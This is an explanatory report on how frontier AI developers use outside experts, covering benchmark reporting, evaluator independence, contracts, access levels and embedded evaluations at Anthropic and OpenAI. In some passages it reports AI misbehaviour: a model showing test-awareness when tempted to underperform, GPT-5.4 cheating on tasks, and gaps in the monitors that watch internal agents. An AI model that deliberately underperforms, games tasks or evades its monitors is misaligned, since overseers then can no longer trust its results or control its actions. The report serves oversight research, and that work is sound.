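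Specialists who assess autonomous AI behaviour have no older profession to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum calls these risks entirely novel, without established ways to assess them. A virologist can compare a model with a colleague or a student, but there is no obvious human baseline for how often a model should notice that it is being tested. What specialists can detect also depends heavily on their access to the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside organisations read the model's reasoning, because some deception, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, may not be visible in the answers alone.

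### How well companies describe these tests

Readers outside the company depend on its published report to know what the specialists did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written by people from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and elsewhere, proposes a standard for what such reports should contain. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

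*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the standard. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they were hardly neutral about its value, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

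Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met partly or fully by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Each report on its own did much worse. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of the o3 tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers got the best performance out of the model, or concrete results that would have led to a different conclusion.

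Some of the omissions could change how a reader sees the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the virologists took a harder version of one of the tests.

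The o3 report shows how the format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the o3 report would reasonably have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the report.

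Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 mentions 33 private questions about biological weapons but gives no example, so a reader cannot tell whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Companies may worry that a sample question would help an attacker or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive details removed, which seems a modest request.

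These were three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. They are also more than a year old, and the comparison left out red teaming and uplift studies, which now matter more to Anthropic's decisions than benchmarks do. Reporting on those has improved in at least one respect, because the September 2026 card includes the scale experts used and a chart of their individual ratings.

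### When experts disagree

Anthropic's scale for uplift runs from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model gave nothing useful beyond a textbook or simple web search. A score of 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, 3 means using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it gave rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer.

Three chemists disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. If the first two did give it a 3, the average is 2, which none of them gave, and the median is 3, which doesn't reflect the third chemist's score. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the chemists may have asked for different things. One may also have been better at getting useful answers. Anthropic has found that users who already know a lot get more from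 models, and that getting the models' best scientific work takes expertise in both the science and the use of language models.

More raters would help, as would having them all rate the same conversations without seeing each other's scores. This would show whether they disagreed about the model or had seen it behave differently. Under STREAM, a company should report how much human graders agreed and describe notable disagreements over what the results mean.

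Experts are most convincing when they can point to a specific error. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that were guesses, errors that another specialist could check. Judging whether a whole plan would work is much harder. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs in practice, and the red teamers graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. Some judgements are also borderline. No expert has yet given a model a 4, but several reviewers of Mythos 5 credited it with design help that "few people could provide on demand", which seems close to a 4.

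*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that the assessment of the most serious risks has drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks" because models keep passing the tests. The criticism has some merit. Mythos 5 did very well on the formal biology tests, and Anthropic concluded that it fell short of the higher threshold largely because experts found it weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from mistakes. But an expert who explains why a plan would fail is giving more than an impression, and the alternative would be to rely on tests that Anthropic itself considers insufficient. Still, outsiders cannot check such a close call without the underlying conversations.

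Meta said in its first framework, in 2025, that the science was not robust enough to give definitive numbers for uplift. It would therefore involve "numerous experts", with third parties where appropriate, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. In effect, when the experts disagree, those decision-makers also choose which ones to believe.

The framework also mentions "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. Consulting more virologists would not resolve this, because they know what a model would need to do to help an attacker but have no special knowledge of when a model will be able to do it. A company that asks one panel both questions should probably give the panel's two answers different weight.

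### Social science and ethics

Social scientists and ethicists have a smaller part in these assessments, but they could help test for manipulation. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had been trying to influence simulated people. Psychologists and political scientists routinely run persuasion experiments on real people, with consent and a control group. Such an experiment would be slower and raise its own ethical problems, but it would measure the effect on real people.

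Deciding how much risk a company should accept raises ethical questions. OpenAI says that some risks, including ethical harm, are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgement for them, but it does not say what kind of expert. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits requires public discussion and input from many groups, which suggests that even a good panel of ethicists would not be enough.

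One outside group, Eleos AI Research, does study an ethical question, namely whether AI systems might have welfare that deserves consideration. Anthropic included Eleos's findings in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and a day later corrected its account of them to match the latest version of Eleos's report. However, Eleos looks at possible harm to the model, not to the public.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

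If a model might help someone make a virus, the developer obviously needs a virologist, but it is less clear whom to ask about users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. Such dependence is outside the four groups of severe risks in OpenAI's governance framework, so the arrangements for assessing those risks offer little guidance.

OpenAI turned first to clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm a conversation down and direct people to professional care. The company says this led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Clinicians in its Global Physician Network, whose fields include psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention, also test how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations.

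Psychiatrists' clinical experience equips them to judge whether a chatbot's reply to someone who is suicidal is likely to help. But dependence on a chatbot can develop over months of conversations that each look harmless, and a review of single replies could easily miss it. Social scientists who can follow many users over time should study how common dependence is, and whether chatbots cause it or lonely people simply use them more.

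OpenAI worked with social scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose study produced troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, says the work led to the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. OpenAI's safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, and waiting for stronger evidence also risked harm to users.

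In October 2025 OpenAI set up a standing group of advisers, described in its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council began with eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. Some had already advised OpenAI on parental controls, including which to build first and how to word the message a parent gets when a teenager may be in distress. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members and described none of them as a psychiatrist.

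Even the original council lacked a specialist in suicide prevention, an obvious gap that the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out. OpenAI could get some of that knowledge from the crisis specialists in its physician network, but they mainly work on how the model responds. The council advises on the company's broader approach, including what healthy chatbot use looks like.

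In the month OpenAI set up the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

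OpenAI continued the project. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the company's age check was at one point classifying about 12% of underage users as adults. So the council was right to worry about minors, although engineers had to measure the problem. The council's warning about dependence is harder to test without giving people the product.

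In March 2026 OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. The council had had similar worries. But AFP mentions opposition only from staff and from investors, who were concerned about OpenAI's reputation. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also includes the advisers. OpenAI was dropping other side projects that week too, such as its Sora video app. The council probably contributed to the decision, but the published accounts don't show that its objection would have been enough on its own.

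OpenAI never promised that the council's advice would be binding. When it announced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It also isn't obvious that psychologists should have had the last word. Altman argued for adult mode on the grounds that the company should treat adults like adults, which is a claim about freedom rather than mental health. A psychologist can estimate how many people adult mode might harm, but an ethicist, a lawyer or a user might reasonably want a say in how many would be too many and whether adults should be free to take the risk.

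A product also needs testing once it exists, even if experts advised on its design. OpenAI had chosen several council members for their knowledge of young people's development. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a watchdog group found that some protections in the product did not work as intended and called it an "unacceptable risk" to children.

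## What makes an outside expert independent of the developer

The watchdog group that criticised ChatGPT's protections for teenagers and the council that advised OpenAI on well-being were both outside the company, but OpenAI had chosen only the council. An external expert is anyone, paid or unpaid, who contributes to a risk assessment but is not the developer's employee. The term covers a biologist on a two-day contract, a former employee who still owns shares, and a government scientist. These experts differ a lot in how easily they could reach and publish a conclusion the developer disliked.

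### First, second and third parties

In product testing, a first-party check is one the maker carries out. A second party has an interest in the product as a user, like a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third party is separate from the maker and has no such interest.

Some outside testers are hard to classify. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Microsoft's AI red team among the external testers of GPT-5. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and sells products built on its models, so it is closer to a second party than an independent third party. It has good reason to look for flaws but less reason to publicise them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has an incentive to find faults, but perhaps also to be lenient if its own model will be tested next.

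The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three kinds of third-party assessment: confirming that the developer's own evaluations are sound, testing the model with different methods, and supplementing the developer's staff. In the third kind, outsiders design tests for the company's internal use, which most people would call consultancy. The Forum also accepts open-ended testing by employees who are sufficiently separate from the teams they check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and does not count a company's internal audit function as independent.

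It helps to separate five kinds of outsider:

- A paid consultant helps the developer with its own assessment, for instance by building a threat model. The developer asks the question and decides what to do with the answer.
- A contracted red teamer attacks the model or its safeguards, usually within limits the developer sets, and hands over the results.
- A third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions.
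- A government institute, such as UK AISI or CAISI, does similar work with public money.
- An auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true, or whether it meets a standard, using information that the public can't see.

The same organisation may do several of these jobs. SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, and Meta lists it among the firms that helped with biosecurity work such as threat modelling and experimental design. The risk is that an organisation ends up checking work it helped to design, as Arthur Andersen partly did when it audited Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

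### Six things to check

An expert is independent to the extent that the developer can't use money, access or a contract to change a finding or keep it from the public. To assess this, outsiders can often find out who chooses the expert, who pays, who sets the scope, what access and time the expert gets, who writes the published account, and who can delay or redact it.

One party can choose an outside expert and another can pay. According to BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, separates the party that commissions a review from the practitioner who carries it out. A regulator could therefore choose the reviewer and bill the company. In frontier AI, the developer normally chooses the reviewer.

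OpenAI says its payments to assessors never depend on the results. That would keep it from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator might still worry about getting the next contract. Other professions treat a client that provides more than roughly 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to its independence. There are not many more than four frontier developers, and an evaluator with four equal clients would get 25% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold may need to be higher in AI. They also want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the company they audit, which would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

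Someone other than the developer could pay the expert. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into. Insurers are another candidate, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

Scope includes the choice of method as well as topic. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives evaluators advice on drawing out a model's best performance, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline with its own coding tool, Codex. This is mostly sensible, because an evaluator with a poor setup could easily declare a dangerous model safe. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100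 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. The advice would become a problem if evaluators weren't allowed to go beyond the baseline.

Outside experts also need to be free to reject results that make a model look better than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and METR's estimate without those successes was about 6 hours.

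Outside testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the model's weights and full internal activity. Testers may also get documents, training details or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

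Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows why access to a model's reasoning matters. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to restrictions on it, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, which looked reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. With black-box access, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

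The last two questions depend on the contract. Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require a tester to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work based on them, and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by these terms couldn't reveal them to readers trying to judge its independence, though OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts.

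Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the version that OpenAI has released to the public. But the public never gets the helpful-only version or most early versions, so findings about those would presumably still need approval. In the same excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years unless the information is a trade secret, but the model is likely to be obsolete by then.

### The company-by-company record

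The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 record contains answers to many of these questions for eight companies. Some come from a survey of the companies, so they are the companies' own descriptions of their conduct.

OpenAI had the most named testers, with nine for GPT-5. They could work with early versions and the final candidate, and at least one had a helpful-only model. The longest continuous access any of them had before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI showed testers its summaries so they could correct factual errors, but it made the final decision on what went into its system card.

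Google DeepMind gave at least one tester three to five weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off. The testers chose their own methods. However, the company paid them, rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports itself. It did not name the testers, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with the ratings or the reports.

UK AISI got an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release. Anthropic let evaluators publish after a review in which it could redact material. For Meta's Llama 4, the Institute found no mention of external testing. Some may have taken place, but the public has nothing to rely on.

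Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave its evaluators the least restrictive terms on paper. They had a helpful-only model and no limits on use, and they could publish after release without asking permission. The one evaluator Z.ai named was an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so it was independent of the company but not of the state.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the record with evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are its findings for the four highest-graded companies:

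| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | UK AISI | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight, including Scale AI, Apollo and Irregular |
| Payment | Unspecified | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Unspecified |
| Deepest access | Unreleased version with full reasoning | Helpful-only version; reasoning where needed | Version with safety filters off | Helpful-only version |
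| Longest continuous access before release | Unspecified | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Unspecified |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Free for tests of the released model; otherwise needs approval | Company writes a summary and has the final say | Unspecified |
| External tests finished before broad internal use | Unspecified | No | Unspecified | Yes |

Each duration is the longest any tester had, so other testers may have had much less time. Google DeepMind now names its testers, but its longest testing period has shrunk. Meta changed more, going from no mention of outside testing to naming eight organisations. Unlike OpenAI, it also finished its external tests before broad internal use.

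Meta's list also shows why names alone aren't enough to judge independence. Scale AI tested how well Muse Spark resisted harmful requests. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer, a role that includes approving Meta's deployments. The test may have been good, but these ties make it hard to call independent.

OpenAI is more open about such ties. It says it has no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR, and that none of them depends on OpenAI commercially. It doesn't say the same of Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio, though it reports no governance ties to any of the six. "No financial ties" is slightly overstated, since OpenAI gives free model credits to any assessor who needs them.

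Some developers did not make progress. In 2025 xAI said it had given unnamed testers more than five weeks with a helpful-only Grok 4, the longest period in the record, but the system card for Grok 4.1 gives no details of outside testing. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. The Institute also found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

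METR later tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.1, so the company consults more widely than the single tester for Opus 4.7 suggests. Testers were still short of time in September, when UK AISI did not finish its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

For its 2026 index, the Institute looked for independent experts whom developers had hired to verify their internal tests of dangerous capabilities. It found no mention of any for the flagship models of the nine companies. Outsiders ran their own tests, but readers had to trust each company about its internal ones.

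### Company goodwill and confidentiality

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Chan thinks evaluators' dependence on companies leads to short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks.

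Brundage and colleagues agree that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, so they know the problem first-hand but would also gain from a bigger market for their services. It is hard to measure how often this pressure changes what evaluators write, because there is no record of what they chose to leave out.

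Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they too mostly depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. Governments may also want the industry to grow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". OpenAI says some of the institutes' findings stay private at the institutes' request.

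Developers have a good argument for keeping some control. A tester with a helpful-only model could obtain instructions for a weapon, and a full description of a jailbreak would help others repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, under confidentiality agreements, once they have shown they can protect it. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details should stay secret.

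This justifies withholding a recipe or a working attack, but it is a weaker reason to hide the terms of the contract or the bare fact that an evaluator found a serious problem. An evaluator can also help readers judge what is missing. METR, for example, has read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret from developers. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, which makes the test useless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without such protection it is hard to trust an evaluator's independence or its results. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log or keep testers' inputs and outputs unless they agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request, but says it isn't always technically possible before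 release.

### From evaluation to auditing

Brundage and colleagues compare outside assessment in January 2026 with what they think it should become. Their comparison covers nine dimensions:

| Dimension | January 2026 | Proposed future |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse, and dependent on each agreement | Standard public reports, with reasons for redactions |
| Access | Mostly what any user gets | Similar to a trusted engineer's, in secure settings |
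| Rigour | A fraction of the best internal teams' effort | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Early proposals and one-off contracts | Agreed professional norms |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots | Continuous, with findings downgraded as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly what the model can do | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers volunteer | Every frontier developer takes part |
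| Independence | Evaluators rely on company goodwill | Access and funding are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialist groups and agencies | Many public and private evaluators who share good practice |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has checked and how much it has taken on trust. Level 1 is an audit of one system, typically over a few weeks, with black-box access to several versions and some internal information. The auditor largely believes what the company says. They estimate that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

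At Level 2, auditors spend months at the company, interview staff, read internal decisions and repeat a sample of the developer's tests. They could discover that a company had published only its best results or ignored its own release procedure, but they would probably miss a deliberate, well-organised deception. An audit at this level might cost $1 million or more.

Level 3 lasts for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything. Level 4 should detect even a determined attempt to cheat and would be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Both could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was practical when the paper came out, and the authors thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 at the earliest.

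The independence rules also get stricter at higher levels. At Level 1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At Level 2, they also need several sources of revenue, a waiting period for people who move between auditor and developer, and published terms of engagement. From Level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, Level 2 for the leading companies. That order seems reasonable, but the supply of auditors is a serious constraint. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and that Apollo, which appears on the 2026 lists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, has a staff of 15 to 20. Demand is also growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding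 their work with evaluators while questions remained about the field's independence.

### Two hard cases

An evaluator that takes no fee, chooses its own methods and has a good reputation still depends on the developer if the developer can refuse it access to the next model. METR's relationship with OpenAI is roughly like this, except that METR gets free credits. An organisation that exists to test frontier models may fear losing access more than it fears a smaller budget.

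When an evaluator relies on the developer for access to future models, any serious criticism it publishes deserves full weight, because publishing it puts that access at risk. A mild report is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have found little or may have chosen its words carefully. The developer could remove much of this doubt by promising access to the next few models, whatever the evaluator finds in this one. It would give up very little by doing so if it already planned to keep working with the evaluator.

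Illinois's SB 315 comes close to guaranteeing publication for an auditor paid by the developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

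The developer pays this auditor but can't suppress the report, so the auditor is better placed than the unpaid evaluator to get bad news to the public. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and might choose a more lenient one next year. A long fixed term would help, as would requiring companies to explain publicly why they changed auditors.

The auditor and the evaluator would also find different things. The Illinois auditor checks compliance rather than outcomes, as do the outsiders who review Anthropic's procedures. Showing that a framework's threshold for biological risk was too high would take an evaluator with access to the model.

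## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Someone who tests a model through an interface can see how it responds, but not what the developer's staff use it for, which systems they let it reach, or how closely they monitor it. Embedded assessment is an attempt to close this gap by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. The practice began in March 2026, and that September *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) set out how companies and evaluators could organise it.

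### What testing from outside misses

Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and train other models, often long before releasing them. These internal agents may have fewer restrictions than the public version, and some can access model weights or training systems. The danger depends on both the model and the permissions, sandboxes and monitoring around it.

Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's figures would not have helped an outsider much either. The company had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the incident began. An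 evaluator who could see which activities were exempt from this monitoring might have asked about those evaluations.

A developer could in principle build a copy of its internal set-up for evaluators to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to check whether the copy was accurate, and that it would soon be out of date because developers keep changing their models' tools and permissions. Remote access to sensitive systems also means sending credentials over the internet, which is a greater security risk than having an evaluator use a company laptop in a company office.

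Developers have reason to hesitate, though, because evaluators working in their offices could overhear information valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, screening what they take away and making them wait before they join a rival. With strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less of this risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

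Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could presumably demand an embedded evaluator's findings too. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in.

### The first two cases

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The work uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses in what the monitors covered and in how reliably they recognised harmful behaviour. METR described one of them as very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is probably the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can find weaknesses an outside tester would miss. METR's account does not mention any check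 of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, such as whether someone reviewed it in time.

In the second case, at OpenAI in July and August, METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They had planned two days on site but stayed for six. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than a small team could read in that time, so the evaluators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

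The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Being on site helped them address some of the gaps, since they could ask how OpenAI had put the datasets together and request a fuller set of transcripts.

Both assessments were useful, but they were small and narrow, and neither shows how well embedded evaluators can prevent incidents. The OpenAI investigation began after the damage. At Anthropic, nobody knows whether the weaknesses would have led to harm if METR had not found them.

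### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. One is what to examine, and their answer focuses on developers' internal use of AI. The other six apply more widely.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
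| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access that staff in similar roles have |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
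| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least once a quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government if other routes fail |

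The case for continuous assessment is that findings go out of date as the developer changes its monitoring. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix still works a month later. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap.

In the same month, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for third-party evaluation, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five demands:

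- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue in such cases.
- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

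The letter focuses more on retaliation than the paper by Charnock and colleagues does, and it would also let evaluators speak directly to the board from the start. The two are otherwise similar, which is not very surprising because two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, signed the letter. People from METR and Transluce, which have since agreed to do this work, also signed it.

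Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. A day later, its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong tests did not find a tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it.

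These claims are precise enough to test. A single transcript could disprove the one about internal use, although no sample could fully prove it. The weakness of the approach is that a cautious developer might pass easily by claiming very little. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually giving evaluators a wider remit, partly so that they can find problems nobody had thought to make a claim about.

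OpenAI's principles, published on 22 September, also start from safety claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the company wants assessors to examine whether the evidence for its claims holds up, whether its teams kept to the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception. It also wants them to test its safeguards with grey-box access. The document lists these four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

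The main differences are over what happens between a finding and its publication. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication, and it may request redactions. Security researchers often give companies such time before they publish a flaw, but a fix can take a long time if nobody is in a hurry. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a time limit on the redaction process and would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see the report and redact sensitive details, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Their quarterly schedule would also make long delays more noticeable. A reasonable compromise would be to give the company a fixed period for repairs, after which the evaluator could publish.

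Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how. Apollo shares their concern, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### From the September pledges to the agreements

Much of this writing responded to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

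According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It provided six METR employees with equipment and a workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators,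 and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

The first major result came on 5 November, after METR had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

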